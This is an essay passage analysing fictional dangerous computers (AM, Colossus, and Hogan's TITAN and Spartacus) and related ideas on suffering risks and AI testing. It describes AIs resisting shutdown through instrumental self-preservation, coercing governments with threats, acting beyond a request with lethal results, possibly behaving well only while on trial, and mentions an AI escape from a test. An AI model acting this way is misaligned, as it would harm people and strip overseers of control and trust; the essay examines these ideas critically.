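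Until AM wakes, each government has a good reason for what it does, since none could easily give up its computer while its enemies kept theirs. AM already has everything it needs because three governments equipped it during their war, whereas Hamilton's brain had to build its own army.

The name AM changed meaning as the machine developed. At first the letters stood for Allied Mastercomputer, and later for Adaptive Manipulator, which suggests that the machine had begun to adjust its own methods. After it woke and linked up, people called it an Aggressive Menace. Finally it called itself AM, as in "I am", from René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". According to The Bedlam Files' *I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream*, strips of teletype code between the scenes spell out that sentence in English and Latin, though the magazine version lacked them. Ellison doesn't explain why Chinese and Russian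 engineers would choose the same English initials as the Americans.

The third name shows that people noticed the danger. For some time, perhaps only hours, they knew what AM was, but Gorrister says that by then it was too late.

### Why AM hates people

When a hurricane knocks Ted unconscious, AM enters his mind and shows him a speech about its hatred, written in neon letters on a steel pillar. AM gives no reason for the hatred in the speech but describes how strong it is. It claims to contain 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It says that the word "hate" written on every nanoangstrom of that length would not equal a billionth of what it feels. A nanoangstrom is far smaller than the nucleus of an atom.

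Ted says he understood why AM hates people while it was in his mind. People had made AM conscious by accident and allowed it "to think, but to do nothing with it". It could not wander, wonder or belong anywhere. It killed almost everyone in a rage and found that it was still trapped, so it kept five people to punish forever. Later editions, as quoted in LitCharts' study guide *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, add that AM could do nothing "with that creativity", which makes it resemble a frustrated artist more than in the magazine version.

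AM can be called uncreative because nearly everything it makes has a human source. It speaks from a burning bush and sends down manna, as God does in the Bible. Even the bird it makes, with a head the size of a mansion, comes from Norse myth, and Ted wonders whether AM took the idea from its prisoners' minds. AM has enormous power to make things but apparently no idea what to make except instruments of torture.

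Ted's second explanation is that AM shares an "innate loathing" which all machines have always felt for the soft creatures who built them. If machines hate people by nature, AM's confinement doesn't explain its hatred, and a computer with a happier life would be just as dangerous. Ellison preferred Ted's first explanation. In a 2013 interview, he described AM as trapped and compared it to "the unloved child of a family that doesn't pay it any attention".

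Ted is also an unreliable narrator. He insists that AM has never tampered with his mind and that he is the only sane prisoner, while accusing the other four of conspiring against him. AM could have planted these beliefs, as well as the story of its own unhappiness, which Ted learned while AM was inside his head.

### The captivity and the killings in the ice

AM has attacked each prisoner's former identity. Benny was a handsome, brilliant college professor, but AM drove him mad and gave him the face and body of an ape. Gorrister was a conscientious objector who marched for peace, and now he shrugs at everything. AM gave Nimdok his name because it likes strange sounds. Nimdok comes back white and shaking from long absences that he never explains. Ted claims that AM has increased the sexual appetite of Ellen, the only woman, but he writes about her with such contempt that his account is hard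 to trust.

AM can stop its prisoners from ageing, starve them for months without killing them, and change how fast time seems to pass. When an earthquake swallows Ellen and Nimdok, AM returns their mangled bodies the same night, and they are soon walking again, Ellen with a limp. AM also prevents suicide so that it can keep tormenting its prisoners. Williamson's humanoids prevent suicide to protect people, but they are almost as hard to escape as AM.

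The plot follows a search for food. Nimdok hallucinates canned goods in distant ice caverns, and the others go along because Ellen hopes for pears or peaches. On the way, AM tells them they may kill the giant bird and eat it, and provides two bows and a water pistol. They reach the caverns and find the cans, but AM has given them no tool to open them. Benny, crazed with hunger, begins to eat Gorrister's face.

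Ted sees that AM will let Gorrister go on suffering without dying. Gorrister's screams have brought down spears of ice from the roof. Ted drives one into Benny and another through Gorrister's throat, Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted then kills Ellen, all within moments. AM has guarded against suicide, but it fails to stop the prisoners from killing one another, and it can't bring them back. "He was not God," Ted observes. Ellison doesn't explain this limit, which is convenient for the plot given what AM could repair after the earthquake.

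The killings hurt AM only because it hates people and wants living victims. A machine that simply wanted humanity gone would have welcomed the four deaths, but they leave AM with only Ted. To keep him alive, AM turns him into a soft, slow creature that has no mouth and cannot harm itself. Ted guesses that hundreds of years have passed since then. He concedes that AM has won, but takes some comfort in knowing that the other four are "safe at last".

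In the 2013 interview, Ellison called the ending hopeful and said it showed a spark of humanity that "will do the unspeakable in the name of kindness". The text supports him, though less firmly than he suggests. Nobody asks Benny, Gorrister or Nimdok whether they want to die, and Nimdok screams as Ellen runs at him. Ted can't read Ellen's last expression and only hopes that it meant thank you. But he had wanted death as much as anyone, and he used the few seconds he had to free the others.

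### *Colossus* and rule by threat

A year before Ellison's story, the British writer D. F. Jones, a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, published *Colossus* (1966), a novel about another defence computer. In the novel, a North American government of the 1990s gives Colossus, a machine sealed inside the Rocky Mountains, complete control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus appeals to the government because a computer can't panic or lose its temper. The President is glad to be rid of the responsibility, but Charles Forbin, the project's chief scientist, has doubts.

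Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, called Guardian. The two computers ask to be linked and begin exchanging mathematics, which quickly becomes too advanced for their makers to understand. Alarmed, the American and Soviet leaders cut the link. The machines respond by launching missiles, and the leaders give in. In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), they restore the link too late to save a Soviet oil complex and the town beside it.

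Forbin's side then tries to disarm the missiles secretly during routine maintenance. Colossus notices and detonates warheads in their silos. In the film it offers the world a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death". It promises to end war, famine and disease, and it predicts that people will come to love it, though Forbin swears he never will.

Jones and Ellison both start with governments that fear each other and hand their weapons to machines, and in both stories the rival machines then combine. Unlike AM, Colossus doesn't want to hurt anyone. Its job is to prevent war, and it concludes that the best way to do this is to rule both sides. Its objective is misspecified because an order to prevent war doesn't say who should govern afterwards. People can also bargain with Colossus, though on very bad terms, because it wants something they can give,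 whereas AM's prisoners have nothing to offer because it has no demands.

A machine without malice might still destroy a city. Suppose the leaders value keeping the link cut at 10 points and a city at 100. They should give in if they think the chance that Colossus will fire is above 10 per cent, because the expected loss is then more than 10 points. Colossus therefore needs them to keep believing that it might fire. If it threatens them repeatedly and never does, their estimate may fall below 10 per cent and they will stop obeying. So it has a reason to carry out some of its threats even if it feels no anger. The threats work only because the leaders care about the city.

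### Whether a machine would hate anyone

In Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde calls AM's motive the "stickiest point" in Ellison's story. She argues that people seek pleasure and avoid pain because they are living creatures, but that machines in fiction usually gain feelings automatically once they become self-aware. She asks where a machine's emotions would come from, and suggests that a conscious machine without emotions might do nothing because it wouldn't "feel like" doing anything.

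Her doubt about the hatred is well founded. Animals evolved anger over a very long time because it helps them drive off rivals and protect their young. Nobody in Ellison's story designs AM to be angry, and Ted calls its loathing innate without explaining where it came from. Her suggestion that the machine might do nothing is less convincing. A chess program works towards checkmate without any emotional desire to win, and AM's builders gave it a war to run, so it presumably had goals before it became self-aware.

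Many writers on AI risk therefore worry more about indifference than about hatred. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this worry in 2008, when he wrote that an AI would neither hate people nor love them, but could use their atoms for something else. On this view, people die as a side effect of a project unrelated to them.

Indifference could explain the first half of AM's history. Each of the three war computers would hold plans for killing the people of the other two powers, so once the machines joined, their combined plans would cover all three populations. The merged machine could destroy most of humanity by continuing to carry out those plans, without any change of goal. Ellison doesn't present it this way, but his phrase about "killing data" fits. Indifference can't explain the prisoners, though, because keeping five people alive for 109 years takes constant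 attention.

One reply is that Ellison was writing about people. He called the story a warning about "the misuse of technology", above all by the military. AM's makers built it to kill, and Ted remarks that it is as thorough as they could ever have hoped. The prisoners can be cruel to each other too. When Ellen weeps for Benny, Gorrister slaps her and then kicks her in the side. On this reading, AM's hatred comes from the war that produced it and needs no separate origin in the machine.

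This is the better way to read the story, but if AM's hatred stands for something human, it provides no evidence about what computers will want. The Bedlam Files calls the story dated yet "disturbingly prescient". That description fits the story's governments, which can't stop automating a war, far better than it fits the machine's feelings.

Another reply is that machines are unlikely to hate people but could still be cruel to them. Colossus kills to make its threats believable. An AI system in conflict with another might likewise harm people the other was trying to protect, as hostage-takers do, with no interest in the hostages themselves. This makes deliberate harm by machines plausible, but it supports Jones's computer much better than Ellison's, because a machine that tortures people to gain something has a reason to stop once it has gained it.

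### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some researchers have asked whether advanced AI could lead to something worse than human extinction. The fullest early treatment is Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They argue that most earlier work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had treated extinction as the worst case. Many people believe that some fates are worse than death for an individual, and they extend this idea to whole civilisations.

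AM's world fits their concept less well than its reputation suggests. AM holds five people for 109 years, a total of 545 years of suffering. That is hellish for each prisoner, but tiny compared with the suffering in human history, which includes nearly 12 million Africans sent into slavery across the Atlantic. By this measure, the story is mainly about extinction, followed by the torture of a few survivors.

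However, Sotala and Gloor also describe a "net suffering outcome", in which, at some point in time, more people lead mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones. AM's Earth meets that condition, since it has five miserable people and no happy ones. Whether the total over all of history would also be negative depends mainly on how happy the billions who lived before AM were, since five more unhappy lives would hardly change it.

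Sotala and Gloor cite Ellison's story only in a footnote, to illustrate a passage about future societies that might keep criminals and other unwanted people alive indefinitely in order to torture them. They take from Ellison the idea of punishment that death can't end, but the torturers in their passage are human beings with better technology, not a computer that hates.

None of the ways Sotala and Gloor list in which a superintelligence might cause suffering depends on hatred. An AI might build vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour. It might run simulations detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious, and then delete them. An AI could do either out of indifference, which weakens the usual contrast between a cruel machine that torments people and an indifferent one that kills them quickly. An AI might also create suffering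 minds to extort something from an opponent that cares about them. For this reason, Sotala and Gloor warn against giving an AI a simple backup goal of reducing suffering. Rival systems could then control it by threatening to cause suffering, much as Colossus controls governments by threatening cities.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of some large project, suffering that a powerful agent inflicts on purpose, and suffering with natural causes. AM inflicts the second kind. Religions taught that hell exists long before Ellison wrote, so at least one later writer on s-risks is too generous in crediting him with originating the whole idea. Readers often compare AM's caverns with Dante's *Inferno*, but in Ellison's story governments build the hell, underground and during a war.

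The nearest technical equivalent to AM in Sotala and Gloor is an AI with a sign error. Suppose an AI contains a complete description of what people value, uses it to score each possible future, and works towards the one with the highest score. If a plus sign were changed to a minus, the AI would work towards the future that people value least. It would then behave as though it hated them, and the more accurate the description was otherwise, the worse the result would be.

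Sotala and Gloor discuss Yudkowsky's proposal that designers avoid ever giving an AI a full account of human values, so that reversing its goal would lead to nothing worse than death. AM shows why this might work. It knows what Gorrister believed in, what Benny was proud of, and that Ellen longs for fruit. A war computer that knew only where people lived could have killed them all, but it could not have worked out how to make these five so unhappy. However, an AI without this knowledge would also be less able to give people the lives they want.

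## A misread order and a dangerous test in Hogan's The Two Faces of Tomorrow

The computer network in James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* has almost no knowledge of people, unlike AM, which can torment its prisoners because it knows them so well. The novel, which Ballantine's Del Rey imprint published as a paperback in June 1979, opens with the network nearly killing a survey crew on the Moon while doing a job they wanted done. In the rest of the book, researchers build a more capable machine, give it a space station to run, and attack it to see what it will do.

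### An engineer's novel

Hogan (1941–2010) grew up in west London and studied engineering at the Royal Aircraft Establishment's college in Farnborough. According to Steve Holland's obituary for *The Guardian*, reposted in Hoodoo's *James P. Hogan, 69, Science-Fiction Author Wrote Inherit the Stars* (2010), he designed electronic instruments in the early 1960s, moved into sales in 1964, and travelled around Europe selling computers for Honeywell from 1968. In 1974 he joined Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, and three years later he moved to Massachusetts to work on its sales training.

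Hogan sold real-time systems, mostly to scientists, he told Truesdale in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview* (1993). A real-time system responds to events as they happen, and it often runs equipment as well as recording data. Hogan had earlier worked as an engineer on control systems for science and industry, according to Prometheus' *A Sure Bet* (1995). When a computer of this kind makes a mistake, it can open the wrong valve or start the wrong motor before anyone has read its output, and the accident in the novel is a mistake of this kind.

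Hogan started writing fiction because he disliked the ending of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He complained about it at work until his colleagues bet him that he couldn't write something better and get it published. He won the bet with *Inherit the Stars* (1977). He quit his job in 1979, after writing four novels.

Hogan gave only a brief reason for making one of those four a novel about AI. In 2001 he told the critic Michael Grossberg that every science fiction writer "has to write a time-travel story and an artificial-intelligence book". *The Hogan interview, part 2* (Grossberg, 2023) also includes a complaint that probably explains more about the novel. Hogan said that many science fiction writers had never been inside a laboratory and drew scientists as caricatures, while he had spent twenty years talking to real ones. The hero of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, Raymond Dyer, runs a university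 laboratory and advises the government on computing. When the technology he helped to develop fails, he proposes an experiment.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), knew Hogan. In his introduction to the 1993 interview, Truesdale describes Minsky pacing his living room in excitement over Hogan's idea for *Realtime Interrupt*, a novel about virtual reality published in 1995. The anecdote doesn't show that Minsky advised on *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, which came out in 1979.

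Hogan returned to AI in *Mind Matters* (1998), a popular history of the field. In his last years he disputed the accepted science on AIDS, evolution and global warming, and he praised the work of Holocaust deniers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hogan, James P* rightly calls his arguments about the Holocaust abhorrent. Readers should not treat him as an authority on science in general, so they should judge the accident and the test in his novel by the reasoning behind them.

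### The accident on the Moon

In the novel, a computer network called TITAN manages much of the world's business by the middle of the twenty-first century. According to the publisher's blurb, copied in the private book catalogue page *Two Faces of Tomorrow*, technology has become too complicated for people to handle, and the network built to cope with it "was also beginning to be overwhelmed". Engineers have therefore added HESPER, a set of programs that teach themselves new ways of solving problems.

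A reader's post on the political website Daily Kos recounts the accident. A survey crew on the Moon decides that the ground must be reshaped for an engineering project, feeds its survey data into TITAN, and asks what resources are available. The HESPER programs make some connections of their own, find a fast solution, and carry it out. The ground ends up as the crew wanted it, but the crew barely survives.

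TITAN takes a question about resources as permission to start work, then chooses a method that ignores the people on the site. Either mistake alone might have done little harm. The crew would have rejected the plan if TITAN had replied with it, and would have been startled but then probably pleased if TITAN had started without permission but used a safe method.

The request left out the condition that the crew should still be alive when the work was finished. Nobody on the crew would have thought to mention this, and any human contractor would have assumed it. The request is a misspecified objective, like Williamson's Prime Directive, but the humanoids give human safety so much weight that nothing else counts, while TITAN gives it none.

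TITAN could have avoided the accident without good morals if its calculation had included the crew, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that TITAN can use bulldozers, which take 500 hours, a violent method, which takes 1 hour, or the violent method after moving the crew away, which takes 48 hours in total. If TITAN compares only the times, it uses the violent method at once, with the crew in place. If it treats the loss of the crew as equal to a 50-hour delay, immediate action scores 51 and it moves the crew first. Fifty hours is far too low a value to put on several lives, but it would have been enough to save them.

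Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure people. The Daily Kos writer points out that to follow it, a machine must understand what a human being is and what counts as an injury, and must foresee the results of its actions. TITAN may have registered the crew only as the origin of a message, in which case the law would not have protected them.

### Common sense as a technical problem

Before he hears about the accident, Dyer gives an interview to Laura Fenning, a reporter who doubts that he understands his machines as well as he thinks. He shows her a simulated world in which his laboratory's programs practise acting safely and predictably. The programs lack the evolved nervous systems and the experience of growing up that help people learn how the world works, so his team is trying to give them common sense, the mass of ordinary knowledge that people use without noticing.

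Real researchers had already tried simulated worlds on a small scale. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed English instructions about toy blocks on an imaginary table. It could stack the blocks, answer questions about them and explain why it had moved one. But it had no information about anything except the blocks, so it could not have drawn any conclusions from being told that a person was standing beside the table.

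The missing knowledge is hard for programmers to write down. Minsky explained why in remarks quoted on the website Zhurnaly: "Anything you learned so long ago that you don't remember learning it seems obvious." He called this the principle of amnesia, and he thought people learn most of what they do before the age of five or six. A surveyor who learned as a toddler not to throw things at other children won't think to include this in a work order thirty years later. Minsky also said that sceptics were wrong to dwell on AI's failure to write Beethoven quartets. He thought a better reason for doubt was that AI couldn't eat with a fork or walk across a room, and that nobody had any real idea how to program such things.

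Even a patient programmer who remembered everything would face too many cases. Suppose 20 kinds of thing might be at a work site, such as people, vehicles, air tanks and cables. Each may be there or not, which gives 2 to the power of 20, or a little over a million, possible combinations. Many need no special treatment, but some do. For example, it may be safe to move a vehicle unless somebody is asleep in it. People handle a new combination by understanding what the things are for, while a program with only a list depends on someone having thought of that combination in advance.

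In *Mind Matters*, a review of Hogan's book, Van Cleave (1998) praises its discussion of how hard it is to program common-sense meanings in English. TITAN's first mistake is a good example. People often phrase a request as a question, as when a passenger asks the driver, "Can you open a window?" A computer that answered "yes" and left the window shut would be useless, so a self-teaching program might reasonably learn to treat some questions as instructions. Hogan's surveyors really were asking a question, but a program that mistakes such a question for an instruction may be applying a rule that has worked hundreds of times.

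Van Cleave also quotes Hogan's paraphrase of Minsky, that people can program machines with "inconsistent or defective logic" and probably have to if they want smart ones. Strict logic copes badly with everyday knowledge. A system that holds that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly has contradicted itself, and in standard logic a contradiction allows it to prove anything. People just make an exception for penguins. A machine that did the same would be working from rules of thumb, which are quick and usually right, but as Van Cleave notes, it could then be wrong as often as people are.

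Matching the human error rate is a poor standard for TITAN, because a surveyor's bad rule of thumb endangers only one site and a colleague may notice it in time. HESPER's rules may apply wherever the network runs, and they control machinery before anybody has seen them.

### The choice after the accident

Dyer has been confident that no serious obstacle lies ahead. Officials then summon him to Washington, where he learns what his technology has done. HESPER has acted in a way that none of its designers intended or foresaw, so they cannot list what else it might do.

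Removing HESPER would prevent another accident of this kind, but it would leave the world with a network that already had trouble keeping up with its work. Keeping HESPER and adding more advanced programs might cure the problem or produce worse accidents. Freezing the technology would avoid unknown dangers, but bottlenecks would grow because the work isn't going to become simpler. Hogan gives every option a serious drawback, and this is one of the better things in the novel. Dyer's government has a real problem and no obviously right answer, which makes it harder to condemn than the governments in Ellison's story.

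If TITAN had needed a person's approval before it moved anything, the accident would not have happened. But if the network makes a million decisions a day and one person can properly check 200, it would need 5,000 people working every day and would lose much of its speed. Five people could handle the checks if TITAN referred only the strangest decision in every thousand, but TITAN would have to identify which decisions were strange. It evidently detected nothing strange in its plan for the crew, and a system with enough common sense to flag that plan would probably have avoided it.

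The human check would still be useful. TITAN could apply a cruder test, such as whether it had ever used a piece of equipment for this purpose before, and stop for approval if it had not. That would catch many novel plans without requiring TITAN to understand people, but it would also slow down the inventiveness for which the engineers installed HESPER. In a world that depends on the network, this partial fix might have given people some years to look for a better one.

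### Janus and Spartacus

Dyer remembers a space station that scientists built for biological research too dangerous to do on Earth, where a leak could have started an epidemic. He suggests doing the same with AI. The government eagerly takes up the idea and chooses a nearly finished orbital city with its own factories. It names the project Janus, after the two-faced Roman god, because the future could go either way, depending on whether the experiment shows that people can use advanced AI safely or that they should develop it no further.

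The system that runs the station is called Spartacus, after the gladiator who led a slave revolt against Rome. The researchers plan to provoke it rather than wait to see whether it rebels. They want to know whether interference can make it actively hostile, and whether they can still switch it off if it does. The armed forces take charge of the operation, and Dyer leads the computing team. He arranges for Fenning to come along as an outside observer, partly because he finds her attractive.

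Spartacus receives everything that a future network on Earth would have. It can maintain itself and upgrade its hardware, using repair drones that can reach all of its equipment and new parts from the station's factories. These abilities make the test far more dangerous, but the researchers would have learned little about the system they meant to use by testing a version without them. Before anyone leaves Earth, they try out the drones in a laboratory to see how well Spartacus copes when people get in the drones' way.

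At first, life on Janus is pleasant. Spartacus runs the station well, and the people aboard can see why the rest of the world might want such a system. Then people begin disrupting the station's operations, and Spartacus tries to restore them. The synopsis of the comic-book edition in PaperBackSwap's *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow* describes these attacks as "a series of escalating tests".

At this stage Spartacus doesn't know that people exist. It perceives the station very differently from humans, and though it knows that things keep going wrong, it has no reason to connect a failed circuit with the creatures moving about in the corridors. As the interference continues, it slowly realises that something outside itself is responsible, and it begins to act against the cause as well as the damage. The people respond with stronger measures because they need to find out whether they can still win,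 and some of them die. Their plans for shutting Spartacus down assume that it will stay as they built it, but it has been changing throughout the test. The fighting ends in peace, against nearly impossible odds.

TITAN and the survey crew misunderstood each other once, over one request, but on Janus the misunderstanding lasts as long as the test. The people take ordinary repairs for the first signs of resistance, while Spartacus treats the experiment as a series of faults. Each side's reaction gives the other a reason to escalate.

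### Where self-preservation comes from

According to TC's (1999) review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the novel's premise is that anything that deserves to be called intelligent will probably be self-aware, that self-awareness will probably bring a survival instinct, and that this instinct could easily lead to a wish to remove threats, including people "and their busy fingers".

The second link is the weakest. Animals have survival instincts because those without them left fewer descendants, not because awareness produced them, and many animals that flee from danger show no sign of thinking about themselves. Hogan used natural selection in a later novel, *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983), in which robots that copy themselves evolve for a very long time and develop their own civilisation. We would expect such robots to try to survive. Spartacus has no ancestors, so its self-preservation has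 to come from somewhere else.

A machine's instinct to protect itself could come from its designers. Dyer's team has been looking for ways to program computers with useful "instincts" that help them respond well to events. A machine that avoids damage to itself saves on repairs, which is why Asimov's manufacturer gave its robots the Third Law. If the instinct comes from designers, they can in principle leave it out or, as Asimov did, rank it below obedience.

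The other source is harder to remove, because self-preservation can follow from almost any lasting job. Suppose a system must keep the power on in one part of a station, and each interruption means an hour without power. The system can post a drone at the switch to keep everyone away, but this uses the equivalent of 2 hours of power a day. If the only interruptions are accidents, at one every ten days, leaving the switch unguarded loses an average of 0.1 hours a day, so the drone would use more power than it saves. If people begin cutting the power six times a day, leaving the switch unguarded loses 6 hours a day, while guarding it uses only 2. The system now blocks people from the switch, although its goal hasn't changed and it has no feelings about being turned off.

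A permanent shutdown would leave the system without power 24 hours a day from then on, so by the same reasoning it should be willing to give up a great deal to prevent one. The humanoids defend their central machine on Wing IV for a similar reason. A system can reason this way without self-awareness, as long as it can predict what will happen to its task if somebody shuts it down.

The example also suggests that the designers could fix the problem by telling the system to count only interruptions that people didn't intend. Deliberate cuts would then not count against it, and it would leave the switch alone however often people used it. But Spartacus could not have followed this rule at the start of the test, because it couldn't tell a deliberate cut from a broken wire. It would first have needed to know that people exist and have intentions. The same lack of common sense that nearly killed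 the survey crew would also have made Spartacus hard to correct.

### What one station can show

Dyer has a strong reason to run the test on Janus, since a failure on a station would kill far fewer people than a failure of the network that feeds and supplies everyone on Earth. The comparison with a biology laboratory is less reassuring, because an intelligent system, unlike a virus, might study its containment. In July 2026 AI agents did escape from a test. Distance becomes a less reliable safeguard as the researchers make the system more capable, and Baen's summary of the novel for the reissue *Cyber Rogues* (Hogan, 2015) raises the possibility that Spartacus will "take the fight to Earth".

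It is also unclear what a hostile Spartacus would prove, because the attacks on Janus may create the hostility that the researchers are testing for. In the power example, guarding the switch becomes worthwhile only at more than two interruptions a day. A system that obstructs researchers who cut its power six times a day might therefore run peacefully for decades among users who leave it alone.

Dyer's team reasonably answers that somebody on Earth would eventually interfere with the network too. Maintenance crews make mistakes, vandals cut cables, and governments may want to take a system back. A machine that stays friendly only while nobody touches it isn't safe to put in charge of a planet. So it matters how Spartacus responds to the attacks, but the test can't show how often attacks would occur, which depends more on people than on the machine.

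The reverse error is also possible, since a system that understood it was on trial might behave well until the trial was over. Spartacus can't deceive the researchers this way early on because it doesn't know they exist. If it understood people better, it would be less likely to harm them by accident, but its good behaviour during the test would be weaker evidence that it was safe.

Then there is the matter of numbers. Suppose that each trial of a system has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in disaster, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through *n* trials with no disaster is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high disaster rate makes a long clean run unlikely. Statisticians commonly look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. They set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal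 to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. Rates above it would produce the clean run less than one time in twenty, so the researchers can rule them out with fair confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates.

| Trials with no disaster | 95% upper bound on the disaster rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | about 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
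| 300 | about 1% |

One clean trial is almost no evidence that a system is safe. A system that destroyed nine stations out of ten would still pass a single test one time in ten. Even 300 clean trials might not satisfy a cautious government, because the true risk could still be 1 per cent per trial. If each trial lasted a year, the chance of at least one disaster in fifty years of use would then be about 40 per cent.

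A failed trial is much more informative than a successful one. If a system has less than a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a single trial will end in disaster less than one time in twenty. If the only trial does end in disaster, the researchers can be fairly confident that the chance is at least 5 per cent, which is far too high for a system that will run the world. A single station can therefore show that Spartacus is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe. This is a sound argument for building Janus, provided that the government is prepared to accept a bad result.

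The assumption of independence is hard to meet. The attacks on Janus don't count as separate trials because Spartacus learns from each one and has changed by the next. Running 300 stations would not completely solve the problem. If they all used the same programs, they might share a flaw that appeared only under conditions found on Earth. Earth also has billions of people who have not attended an orientation course, and no other population at a safe distance.

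### Whether the peace depends on luck

The Daily Kos writer calls the ending happy and thinks it makes sense within the story, while conceding that it was very unlikely. TC found the plot predictable and complained that Hogan turned to the fight against the machine so quickly that he never answered his original question of whether an AI would threaten humanity. TC still enjoyed the fight somewhat and thought the characters had more depth than usual for Hogan.

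These judgements are compatible. Readers of adventure novels expect the heroes to succeed, so they can predict an outcome that would be very unlikely if anyone ran the experiment. TC's complaint about the unanswered question is also fair. The officials in Washington first asked what to do about HESPER, a set of programs already running in TITAN. Spartacus is a new and much more capable system, so they learn little from a war with it about whether HESPER is safe to keep.

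Hogan does prepare for the peace by giving Spartacus the ability to learn. It gradually discovers that something outside itself is acting on the station. A machine that can discover this might also work out that these outside causes have purposes and are trying to make sense of events too. The misunderstanding that started the war could then end. If people also stopped their attacks, Spartacus would gain little by continuing to fight. In the power example, it would not need the drone at the switch once nobody was cutting the power.

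But the same discovery could just as easily have made things worse. Spartacus repairs what it thinks are faults, but once it knows that people cause them, it also knows that it can prevent them by removing the people. Understanding people helps it cooperate with them or fight them more effectively, and its ability to learn doesn't determine which it will choose. It would also have good reason to distrust an offer of peace, since the people making it came to Janus to attack it and can destroy the station.

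Peace also depends on timing, because Spartacus has to understand people before it has killed them all and before they decide to destroy the station. As an invented example, if there is an even chance that it understands them in time, an even chance that it then chooses to spare them, and an even chance that they hold back long enough to let it, and these chances are independent, all three go well one time in eight. Hogan's own odds seem to be lower, so although his premises make peace possible, he needed luck to bring it about.

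He had reasons for wanting it. His first editor, Judy-Lynn del Rey, taught him that a novel needs sympathetic characters who are working on "problems that matter", as he told Truesdale. If the armed forces had just blown up the station, Dyer would have solved nothing, and the world would still have had the bottlenecks that worried it. Hogan also believed strongly in technology. In *The Hogan Interview, part 6* (Grossberg, 2023), he said he found it hard to imagine real freedom without technology advanced enough to end material shortages. He gave that interview more than twenty years after the novel came out, but the view fits a story in which a permanent freeze on AI would count as a defeat.

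Dyer's superiors would have less excuse for optimism. They set out to learn whether Spartacus would turn hostile and whether they could still switch it off. On Janus it did turn hostile, and they could not switch it off. Even if they overlooked the deaths and counted the peace as a success, they would have only one. To bring the upper bound on the chance of failure down from 95 per cent to 26, they would need to build nine more stations and have every one of them end as well as the first.

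## How the stories reached a wider public through radio, film and games

Hogan's novel first appeared as a science fiction paperback, and the other three stories in magazines that few people outside the field bought. Williamson's story later became a radio play, Ellison's a computer game and Hogan's novel a comic. But HAL 9000 and Skynet, probably the two best-known dangerous computers in fiction, come from films that were not based on any of the four works.

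Claims that these films borrowed from the stories are best supported by a record, such as a licence, a credit or a statement by the author. Resemblance alone proves little, because stories about machine revolts share so many features.

### Williamson on NBC

In April 1950 the American network NBC started *Dimension X*, a series of half-hour science fiction plays. That month it broadcast "With Folded Hands", the first of several stories that the series took from *Astounding*.

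It is unclear how many people listened, but even a small radio audience could be much larger than a magazine's. The United States had about 43 million households in 1950, and more than nine in ten had a radio. If one in a hundred of those tuned in, the play reached roughly 400,000 homes, most of them only once, for half an hour.

The story lasted longer in print. Professional science fiction writers voted it one of the best novellas up to 1965, so it was included in *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame, Volume Two* (1973). The anthology kept the story available to science fiction readers, but the vote reflects only its standing among writers and isn't evidence of its standing with the public.

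### A game that Ellison said nobody could win

Ellison's story first spread through anthologies, including Asimov's *The Hugo Winners, Volume Two* (1971). In November 1995 the publisher Cyberdreams released a computer game with the same title. Ellison wrote its 130-page script treatment with David Sears, a magazine writer who had never worked on a game, and voiced AM.

Sears asked Ellison why AM had saved these five people. The magazine story hardly answers this, so the two men gave each prisoner a past to be ashamed of. Benny, a professor in the story, becomes an army officer who killed his own men. Nimdok becomes a Nazi doctor whose research AM uses to keep its prisoners alive. AM sends each prisoner into a separate adventure that plays on their worst failing. When the player makes a character behave well, a "spiritual barometer" rises, which improves the player's chance of destroying AM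 at the end.

In five of the game's seven endings, the last character becomes a soft creature with no mouth, as Ted does in the story, so players who lose get Ellison's ending. In the best ending, the player shuts down AM along with the Russian and Chinese computers, which have survived as separate minds inside it. The player then watches over the Earth while 750 people wake from frozen sleep on the Moon and return to resettle it. This could not happen in the story, where AM has killed everyone except its five prisoners.

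Two of the other endings are less comforting, because people defeat the machine they feared but still fail to regain control. In one, the Russian and Chinese computers help the player make AM harmless and then take its place. In another, the player disables only part of AM's mind, and the surviving part cuts off life support to the sleepers on the Moon.

Before the release, Ellison promised a game that "you cannot possibly win". Sears said he had persuaded Ellison that a game with only bad endings was a mistake, yet in 2013 Ellison still insisted that players could not beat it. Players can win, and this changes the meaning of the story. In the original, Ted's one generous act is to kill his companions, which leaves AM as powerful as before. In the game, prisoners who face up to their past can switch off a computer that fills the planet. That is a hopeful view of people, but it doesn't explain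 why a machine's defences should depend on its prisoners' characters. The prisoners' new histories also make the torture look partly like punishment, which is less frightening than torture for no reason.

The French and German versions of the game *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* left out Nimdok's chapter, probably because of its Nazi setting, which made the best ending harder to reach. This brought them closer to the unwinnable game Ellison had said he wanted.

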